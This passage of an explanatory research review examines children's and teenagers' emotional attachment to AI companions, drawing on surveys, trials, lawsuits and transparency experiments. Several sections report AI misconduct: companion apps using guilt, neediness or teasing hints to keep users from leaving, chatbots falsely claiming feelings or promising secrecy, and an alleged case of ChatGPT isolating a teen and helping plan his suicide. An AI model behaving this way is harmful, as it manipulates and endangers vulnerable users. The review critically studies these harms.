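| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| University of Ottawa | 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4–12, May 2025 to March 2026 | Ever asking a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships | 21% |
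| Bickham and colleagues | About 2,850 chatbot users aged 13–17, late 2025 | Often or almost always using chatbots to express thoughts and feelings | US 31%, Brazil 34%, France 14% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever using AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of everyone |

Emotional use may well have grown between autumn 2025 and March 2026, but the survey questions differ too much to measure the increase or confirm that it almost tripled. A girl who asks ChatGPT whether to text a boy back has discussed a personal problem, though she might not call the answer emotional support. Common Sense Media also let children say how often they discussed feelings or problems with AI. Among AI users, 14% chose "less than once a month", and only 13% did so at least weekly. Older children were more likely to have had these discussions,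 at 48% of AI users aged 16 and 17 compared with 29% of those aged 9 to 12.

The figures from Bickham and colleagues look high for different reasons. They exclude everyone who has never used a chatbot, and "often" has no fixed meaning. A boy who opens a chatbot twice a month, usually to complain about school, could truthfully say he often uses it to express his feelings.

Parents report less chatbot use than teenagers do. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and another 28% weren't sure. Parents may know even less about emotional use. Only 18% would be comfortable with it, which gives teenagers a reason not to tell them.

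Some survey questions are too broad to measure companionship well. The Jed Foundation, an American mental health charity, found that nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, but just over one in ten talked to it for companionship. The first figure would include a student who was stressed about an essay and asked ChatGPT for help with it.

### Friends, partners and friends of friends

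Estimates of how many teenagers use AI for friendship or romance vary even more. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, as showing that 42% of teenagers have used chatbots for friendship and 19% for romance. Robb and Mann's figures are much lower, at 9% for friendship and 8% for romance.

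The survey may also have asked teenagers about people they know. In Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now*, the Center's Elizabeth Laird describes students reporting things like "I know someone who considers AI to be a friend". Futurism also describes answers about knowing someone who uses AI personally. Many students can answer yes to such a question even if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 2% of students have had a romance with a chatbot, and that each student answers for herself and ten friends. If romances are spread evenly among friendship groups, about 20% of students will truthfully say yes (1 − 0.98¹¹ = 0.20).

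Bickham and colleagues found that, among American chatbot users, 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend. Teenagers can hold this view without having befriended a chatbot. Boys were also more likely to role-play frequently (40% against 23%). In the Pew survey, by contrast, boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same kinds of tasks.

### Would they rather talk to a chatbot?

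In Robb and Mann's survey, 67% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions less satisfying than those with friends, 21% found them about as satisfying and 10% found them more satisfying. But Robb and Mann asked everyone, including the 28% who had never used a companion. These non-users may all have answered "less satisfying", so up to 43% of users could have found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. At most 14% of users could have found them more satisfying, so Klein's statement that about one in three did is wrong.

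Trust was limited too. Half of the teenagers trusted a companion's information or advice only a little or not at all, and 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely. Those aged 13 and 14 trusted it more often than those aged 15 to 17 (27% compared with 20%). These figures measure epistemic trust. The closest evidence on social trust is that 12% of users said one reason they used companions was that they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. The robot studies found little evidence that children confided more in a machine than in an adult.

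A third of users had discussed something important with an AI companion instead of a person. Robb called this number worrying, though about half of that third had done it only once or twice, and 4% of users did it frequently. Common Sense Media later asked children whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems. Only 5% chose an AI chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. The two results are compatible, since a teenager can sometimes confide in a chatbot and still prefer to talk to a person.

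Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) announced a report in which 80% of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions and only 6% spent less. These figures hardly support the comments in the same announcement by James Steyer, the organization's head, who spoke of a generation replacing human contact. However, the 6% may be the teenagers whose friendships are most at risk.

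### Lonelier teenagers, and more of them anxious

In the Ontario survey, 57.7% of teenagers who turned to AI for emotional support met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other students. Those who turned to AI also felt lonelier and less sure that they mattered to other people.

The first percentage is about twice the second. After Bonnesen and her colleagues adjusted for loneliness, feelings of mattering, demographic differences and use of AI for schoolwork, serious problems were still 26% more common among students who sought emotional support from AI. Much of the original gap therefore overlaps with these other differences. But the adjusted figure isn't necessarily closer to the effect of AI. If chatbots make students lonely and loneliness makes them anxious, adjusting for loneliness removes part of that effect from the estimate.

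Bonnesen suggests treating emotional use of AI as a sign that a young person needs more human support. As a screening test by itself, it would miss most students with serious problems. The published percentages imply that about 35% of all the students met the criteria for serious problems, and that roughly two-thirds of those students had not turned to AI for support.

Common Sense Media found a similar pattern with AI use in general. Among children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Happiness differed less, averaging 7.9 out of 10 for daily users and 8.5 for children who never used AI. Among AI users, 48% of those who found it hard to make friends had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who found it easy.

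The organisation also reports that 29% of young AI users showed at least one of three signs of dependency: finding homework hard to start or finish without AI, expecting a month without AI to be hard, and sometimes feeling that AI understood them better than most people did. Showing one of these signs falls well short of emotional over-attachment. Only the last is clearly emotional, and 11% of users agreed with it, compared with 25% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI.

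The purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and found that links with poor mental health were strongest when people used AI to meet social or emotional needs. Use for learning was generally either unrelated to poor mental health or associated with better mental health, though much of this evidence comes from university students. Home life may matter too. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* links emotional abuse to greater dependence on AI among adolescents, but the study did not measure their loneliness or their reasons for using AI.

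### Which came first?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questioning each teenager only once, so it cannot show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, chatbot use leads to loneliness, or something else causes both. For example, a fourteen-year-old might report that she is lonely and talks to a chatbot every night. She may have started chatting after her best friend moved away, or she may have lost her friends after she started chatting and stopped answering their messages. Her parents' divorce could also have made her lonely and kept her awake with her phone. She would give the same answers in all three cases.

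To learn whether poor mental health leads teenagers to rely on AI companions or results from it, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly and see which changes first. In one such study of Chinese adolescents, described by Nagata and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Wanting to escape from feelings and wanting social connection partly explained the link. This favours the view that poor mental health comes first, though dependence on AI covers more than companion use, and one study can't rule out harm to some teenagers.

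Results from older groups are more mixed. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt more supported by chatbots later had slightly more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. But it also linked feeling supported directly to slightly less loneliness.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four Western countries for a year. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Loneliness probably leads some people to chatbots, but the evidence on whether chatbots make them lonelier seems to depend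 on how researchers measure loneliness.

### Three weeks with Replika

Researchers can settle the direction of cause and effect by choosing who uses a companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants were 18 to 72 years old, with an average age of 34, and 155 completed the full 21 days.

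The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group wanted company and support more after one and two weeks (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5), but this difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. It could easily have missed a small harm or benefit, and it was far too small to detect rare disasters like the teenagers' deaths that led to the lawsuits.

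Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more at the start anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness was almost unrelated to anthropomorphism (0.03). People who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported a larger effect on their relationships (0.52). The researchers conclude that anthropomorphism is a key step in how chatbots affect people's social lives, and say this may be cause for concern.

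The reported effects were mostly good. By the last day, people who found Replika more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71). But how humanlike they found it was not linked to their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so those who enjoyed it may have rated it highly on everything. Even in the word-game group, people who saw the games as more humanlike tended to report a larger effect on their social lives.

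In one of the other adult trials that Guingrich and Graziano summarise, Fang and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Those who talked for longer were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. These differences were small, and because participants chose how long to talk, longer use may not have caused them. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes might have happened anyway.

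These trials are only indirect evidence about teenagers. Guingrich and Graziano paid adults to use a companion and told them not to share sensitive information, whereas a teenager may open the app to share a secret. Adolescents are also still learning how to make and keep friends. Wanting company, rather than loneliness itself, predicted who saw the chatbot as humanlike. That result is the most worth testing with teenagers, especially since wanting connection also helped to explain dependence among the Chinese adolescents.

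Four weeks after the experiment, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. Replika was therefore not especially habit-forming for adults who had been paid to try it. This result may not apply to the 13% of American teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who used a companion every day, because they had chosen to do so.

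## What is the evidence that emotional over-attachment harms children?

Researchers have not shown that emotional bonds with robots or chatbots commonly harm children, but few have run studies that could detect such harm. Most of the careful research on how such companions might cause harm involves adults. The most serious evidence about minors comes from lawsuits over the deaths of a few teenagers.

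Emotional over-attachment is, by definition, reliance that harms the child. It is still an open question whether, and how often, a strong bond with an agent leaves a child worse off than she would otherwise have been. A fourteen-year-old who chats with a companion until two in the morning is losing sleep, but if she would otherwise have watched videos until two, the companion isn't the cause.

A child's bond with a robot or virtual character could reduce the time she spends with people, become hard to give up, or teach her to expect too much of her friends. A company could exploit the bond to keep her online. A child in danger might rely on a chatbot that doesn't help her.

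### Time away from people

The most detailed test of whether AI companions replace human contact involved adults. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and spending less time with others was associated with lower well-being.

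The effect was tiny. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others than average. That reduction was associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower (0.17 × 0.14).

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year may have turned to chatbots as a result. Earlier chatbot use did not directly predict well-being a year later. Almost two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. De Freitas points out that two other studies of this question in adults had no comparison group that did not use AI.

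The closest thing to an experiment on children is the Qrobot trial, in which autistic children became more sociable after their families put the robot away. But extra attention from their parents may explain the change, and the researchers did not measure how attached the children were. Few teenagers say they spend more time with AI companions than with friends. Companions could still take time from friendships, since a teenager could give up an evening a week with her friends and still spend more time with them than with a chatbot.

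### Hard to give up

Studies of teenagers who depend on chatbots suggest that unhappiness often comes first. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes Danish high-school students who used chatbots for social support. They were lonelier than other students, had less support from people, and tended to turn to the chatbot when they were in a bad mood, felt lonely or needed to confide in someone. In the study of 3,843 Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A study of that size should have detected even a fairly small average effect in that direction.

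Dependence could still make things worse for some of these teenagers, as drinking can for someone who drinks because she is unhappy. An average over thousands of adolescents would hide this harm if it affected only a few.

Adults often stop using chatbots on their own. Of the 439 people who completed both surveys in the Character.AI study, 108 had stopped by the second. Those who had mainly wanted companionship were about as likely to have stopped as those who had wanted something else, though heavier users were more likely to continue. So wanting company did not by itself make it harder to stop, at least among adults who stayed in the study.

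### Learning what a friend is

Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has studied children and robots since the 1990s, argues that such machines offer companionship without the demands of friendship. A human friend gets bored, disagrees and sometimes needs help at a bad time. A child who spends years with an agent that does none of this might find real friends disappointing, or never learn to put up with them.

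Researchers would have to follow children's friendships for years to test for this harm, but chatbots fluent enough to serve as friends have been widely available only since about 2022. The indirect evidence is mixed. The children in Seattle who insulted their AI toys got only friendliness in return, which is a poor lesson in how people react. But many teenage users say they have used a social skill in real life after practising it with an AI companion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a companion's constant availability could make human relationships seem like hard work, but they did not ask participants what they expected of their friends.

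Some companion chatbots also say they need the user. A child may learn from them that she mustn't leave a friend, which is perhaps a worse lesson than she would learn from a chatbot that expresses no needs.

### Pleading at the end of a chat

Companies that earn money from subscriptions and advertising have a reason to keep users chatting when they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations with each app. In each one, the language model GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list.

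In five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies used guilt, neediness, curiosity or a similar tactic to stop the user leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and was 26.5% for Character.AI. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so a companion app doesn't have to behave like this. The audit can't show that anyone designed the tactics on purpose. A language model playing a character in love could produce such replies because clingy goodbyes are common in fiction.

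The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults, aged 42 on average, chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
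| Says she needs the user and asks them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that they are leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that she has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a friendly goodbye did, but enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after one of the manipulative replies, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who told Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

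Guilt explained none of the effect, and the neediest of the five replies kept people for the shortest time. These results fit poorly with De Freitas's later theory that companions keep users by appealing to their wish to give care. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the researchers had doubted that this was long enough to produce much guilt. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might feel more.

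None of the participants was a child. De Freitas predicts that adolescents will be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops ahead of their impulse control. Younger children often look after robots, so a plea might work better on them than on adults, but a group of fifteen-year-olds might just find it funny. The children's robot Miko 3 also produced such lines with an adult tester. An extra minute of chat is a small harm. The tactic would matter much more if it worked night after night, which the experiment did not test.

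### A child in danger

A bond with a chatbot could be most dangerous when a child in crisis confides in it instead of a person and it responds badly. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. General assistants have had problems too. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide and concluded that all three needed "further refinement" (Fortune, 2025). Companies have since replaced those models. OpenAI has also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which are closer than single questions to how a distressed teenager might use a chatbot.

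Tests like these show how a chatbot responds, but not what a child does next. Some users report benefits. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Neither these users nor families who believe that a chatbot contributed to a death can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

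Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. According to Nolan (2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), he had been having sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He had also been struggling with his mental health (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

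His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, among other claims. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders that August. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbots' memory, which she said captured a psychiatric profile of children.

Character.AI said that it cared deeply about its users' safety and argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the suit. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier cases in which people had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive that output, according to a news report published by the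 Free Speech Center. Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the other claims proceed. Her ruling did not establish that a chatbot had caused the death.

No jury considered that question. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others, including one over a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement.

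By then Character.AI had announced, in October 2025, that it would check users' ages and stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. Lawyers for the families doubted how well this would work. They also worried that young users who depended on their characters would suddenly lose them, as Moxie's owners had lost their robots. A study of the same teenagers before and after the ban could have tested whether companions cause several of the harms attributed to them.

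Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain other assets for $20 million. The app is to keep running, but in early December the sale still needed court approval.

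The sale includes 21 million user accounts, many of which presumably contain private conversations. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for protecting users' data, and that the company's standard sale contract included none of them. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. But someone who confided in a character at 16, in 2024, is an adult now, so that promise may not cover what she wrote as a child.

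### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), alleges that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, that the chatbot became his confidant and isolated him from the people close to him, and that it later helped him plan his death. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, but that the company never stopped the conversations.

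OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI's filing as saying he also told ChatGPT that people had ignored his appeals for help. LexisNexis reports that the company also blamed "misuse" of its product. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

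Some of these claims can be true at the same time, because a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between. According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but that number means little without context, since advice to call a suicide helpline may count as a mention.

A California court has since joined the case with others against OpenAI. In July 2026 there were about two dozen such suits, on behalf of adults as well as children, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge approved the plaintiffs' leading lawyers only in August (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*), so a verdict may be years away.

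In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. The states also cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. These are allegations too, although the states may obtain internal documents that researchers would never see.

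### What one death can show about cause

A chat log can prove that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply or that a safeguard failed. This evidence is useful on its own because a company can fix the fault without waiting for statistics. But it can't establish whether a child who died would have survived without the chatbot. A history of suicidal thoughts doesn't prove that the child would have died anyway, because a bad reply may do the most damage to someone who is already at risk.

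Counting cases doesn't answer the question either. If a million teenagers use a companion every day, and six in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, about 60 of those users would die by suicide each year even if companions had no effect. Some of them would leave behind long conversations with a companion. If companions raised the risk by a quarter, there would be 15 more deaths, and nobody could tell from the logs which deaths those were. An experiment with a few hundred people could not detect such an increase. Researchers would need to compare usage and health records for very large numbers of teenagers, much as they do to find rare side effects of a drug.

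The two cases also differ in how much they involve attachment. A dangerous answer could hurt a child who was using the chatbot for the first time. Attachment matters if the bond made a boy believe the answer or stopped him from turning to people, as Adam Raine's family alleges. Proving that would require evidence about his life outside the chats.

### Which children are most at risk?

Anxious children and those who get on less well with their families seem more drawn to a chatbot that acts like a friend. In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, along with a parent of each, read two chatbot conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. One chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. The other was supportive but more formal, and said AI has no feelings.

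Among the 253 young people who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the chatbot that said it cared and 14% preferred the one that said AI has no feelings, compared with 29% of parents. The young people also rated the chatbot that said it cared as more trustworthy and felt much closer to it emotionally. In most experiments with robots, however, a warmer manner hardly changed children's ratings.

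Young people who preferred the caring chatbot scored about 0.64 standard deviations higher on anxiety than those who preferred the more formal one. They also reported more stress, but their depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. Their parents rated their family relationships about half a standard deviation worse. Only about 35 young people chose the more formal chatbot, so these estimates are rough. The caring chatbot also praised the student and sounded more natural, so its appeal may have had little to do with its claim to care. Because the participants only read the conversations, the study shows who might be attracted to such a chatbot but not who would be harmed by using one.

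Lonely teenagers may be more likely than others both to benefit from a companion and to be harmed by one. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between using a companion and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest. It also cites research that links heavy use and weak support from people to lower well-being.

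There is less data on autistic children. Only 15 of the young people in Kim's study had an autism diagnosis, too few to analyse separately. The Qrobot trial included only autistic children, so it can't show that they are at greater risk than other children.

The concern about very young children is based mostly on theory. They are the most likely to believe that an agent has feelings and the least able to judge its advice. In a 2010 essay on robot nannies, Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield used research on attachment disorders to warn against letting robots replace parents as carers. But a toddler who plays with a talking toy for an hour is still cared for by her parents, and the studies of AI toys were much too short to detect lasting harm. The known deaths in these lawsuits involve teenagers and adults, who can use a chatbot for hours without anyone noticing.

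### Has the alarm outrun the evidence?

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still think people are too worried. The trials of companions found no clear harm on average, and the long-term studies found small effects that could run in either direction. Most teenagers would rather talk to their friends than to a companion. Deaths also get more news coverage than benefits, such as when a shy boy practises a conversation with a chatbot and then has it with a classmate. Restrictions can also hurt teenagers who have nobody else to talk to at night by taking their companion away.

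Sceptics are right that nobody has shown that AI companions make the average teenager worse off. Their argument is much weaker for children who are already in serious trouble, because small trials with adults don't show that these children are safe. It is unreasonable to demand proof of harm across a whole population before fixing a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

### Deception without measurable harm

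Some critics object to these agents even if the agents do no measurable harm. Turkle considers a machine's display of care inauthentic because the machine doesn't care, and the Sharkeys object to robot nannies partly because they involve deception. On this view, a girl who loves a companion for years and is happy throughout has still lost something, as has a woman whose friends are all secretly paid to like her.

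The usual reply to the concern that these robots deceive children is that children know they are pretending. On this view, children have always loved things that can't love them back, such as imaginary companions and soft toys, and people don't generally consider soft toys deceptive.

That argument applies better to a stuffed bear than to a robot that talks. Children who said they were only pretending about a stuffed animal did not say so about the robot dinosaur Pleo. Also, when a companion says it missed a child, the words come from a company's product and not from the child's imagination, as they would with a bear.

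An agent could avoid false claims by saying plainly that it has no feelings. That would remove much of the deception for a twelve-year-old, though probably not for a three-year-old who doesn't understand the statement. Children might still bond with the agent. In Kim's study, the chatbot that denied having feelings still scored 2.8 out of 5 for emotional closeness. The young people who used it were not necessarily deceived, any more than someone who cries at a film is. Turkle's concern about authenticity would still apply to them, but it would then be about what makes a relationship worthwhile, and parents may reasonably disagree about that.

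Harm is harder to dispute when a child acts on a robot's false claim. A child who believed Miko 3's promise to keep her secrets, for example, might tell it something she would never knowingly tell a company. A robot that looks pleased to see her misleads her about very little.

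## Which designs and rules reduce the risk, and is there evidence that they work?

Telling children that a robot can't think or feel makes them see it as less human and often trust it less. The effect on how close they feel to it is less consistent. Researchers have tested few other safeguards with children, and these experiments did not measure whether the safeguards prevent over-attachment. New York and California have nevertheless passed laws on chatbots that imitate friendship, and New York has banned the sale of toys that contain them.

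### Telling children what a robot can't do

In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spend about 12 minutes with a NAO robot. The robot chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An assistant in the same room secretly controlled it.

The robot NAO said the same things to every child, while an experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. For a randomly chosen half of the children, she explained what the robot lacked. When NAO asked about the child's favourite colour, for example, she said that machines don't like or dislike anything. Later she said that NAO was plastic and wires and couldn't be happy or sad. The other children heard equally long remarks about colours, football or fairy tales.

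| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Heard unrelated remarks | Heard what NAO lacks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | Yes |
| NAO can think, choose and have feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 | Yes |
| NAO is a kind of person, not a fake or a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 | Yes |
| Talking to NAO felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | Yes |
| NAO is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | Yes |
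| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | No |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | Yes |

The drop in the second row is very large, at about three standard deviations, but those questions closely matched what the experimenter had just said, so some children may have been repeating her. Van Straten and colleagues added the less similar questions in the third row for this reason, and the drop there was still about 2.1 standard deviations. On a picture scale from human (1) to machine (9), however, the groups differed by only 0.6 standard deviations. Even children who had heard all 14 explanations averaged 6.0, close to the midpoint of 5.

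Children's trust in the NAO robot fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. The questions asked whether NAO was honest and could keep a secret, so they mainly measured social trust. The researchers suggest that children may have felt the robot had hidden its limits from them. The experimenter also made NAO look incompetent by having the child give an answer it couldn't handle and by turning it around so that it carried on facing the wrong way. Some of the lost trust may therefore come from watching the robot fail. A toy that runs on a language model would cope better with an unexpected answer, and telling a child that she can't really talk to it, as the experimenter did with NAO, would be untrue.

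Closeness hardly changed, with a measured difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Van Straten and colleagues conclude that children's friendship with a robot doesn't depend on how human they think it is, and point out that children this age also feel close to animals and television characters. They may be right, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a slight increase in closeness to a decrease of about 0.5 standard deviations.

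### When the robot says it

In *Transparent robots* (2023), a larger experiment from the same Amsterdam research school, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or did not. Children who were told this did feel less close to the robot, and they trusted it less. They also anthropomorphized it less, which statistically accounted for part of both effects. This counts against the idea that closeness is independent of what children believe about the robot.

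The two results may differ only because of sample size. An experiment with 276 children has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for 144 children. Another possible reason is that the robot itself gave the information in only one of the studies. The 2020 team had avoided this because a robot that describes its own limits seems self-aware, but the method evidently still worked in the other study.

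A third experiment, *The wizard and I* (2022), complicates this. In it, 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a NAO robot. The robot's operator either worked openly or stayed hidden, and the robot described itself to some of the children. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less independent and less human, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it as much. When the robot described itself, children saw it as less similar to them, but their closeness and trust didn't change. Children enjoy puppets even when they can see the puppeteer, so perhaps knowing about an operator does little to reduce their enjoyment of a robot.

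Earlier attempts had mostly failed to change even what children believed. Van Straten and colleagues report that Turkle's group explained to children how a robot worked and let them control it, but this did not reduce the children's sense of companionship. In another study, children still credited a robot with free will after watching someone program it. In a third, introducing a robot as a machine instead of a friend changed where children looked but not what they said about its mind. Van Straten and colleagues think these explanations failed because they covered how the robot worked and not whether it could think or feel. This is plausible, because children often see no contradiction between being built and having a mind.

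None of the three Amsterdam experiments included preschoolers or teenagers. The closest evidence on teenagers comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which 11- to 15-year-olds read two chatbot conversations. They felt less close to the chatbot that said AI has no feelings, and rated it less human (3.30 out of 5, against 4.03 for the other).

Kim and colleagues also report that the two chatbots seemed similarly helpful, which would mean that honesty doesn't make a chatbot seem less helpful. Their averages make this doubtful. The gap in helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88) was larger than the gap in trust (3.95 against 3.64), which they treat as real. A simple comparison of the averages would have found the helpfulness gap significant, but their statistical adjustments made it non-significant. The honest chatbot was also more formal, so a warm chatbot that is honest about having no feelings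 might do better.

### Do reminders help people who already know?

New York and California ask companies to remind users that an AI companion isn't a person, as WUWM reports. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may not work and could further distress people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. A reminder might therefore encourage these people to confide more.

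Their paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, but it fits what some teenagers report. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. These accounts can't show that reminders are useless, because the same teenagers might have felt worse without knowing, but they suggest that ignorance isn't the main problem at this age. A sixteen-year-old who opens Character.AI usually knows what it is, though an eight-year-old may be unsure about a robot like NAO.

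*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends the opposite, that chatbots state explicitly that they are not people, have no feelings and can't replace human care. It found that people who disclosed more to companion chatbots had lower well-being, but it did not test the effect of such a statement either.

The timing of reminders may matter as much as the wording. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A fourteen-year-old who chats for two hours would stop before the first reminder was due.

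### A robot designed for attachment

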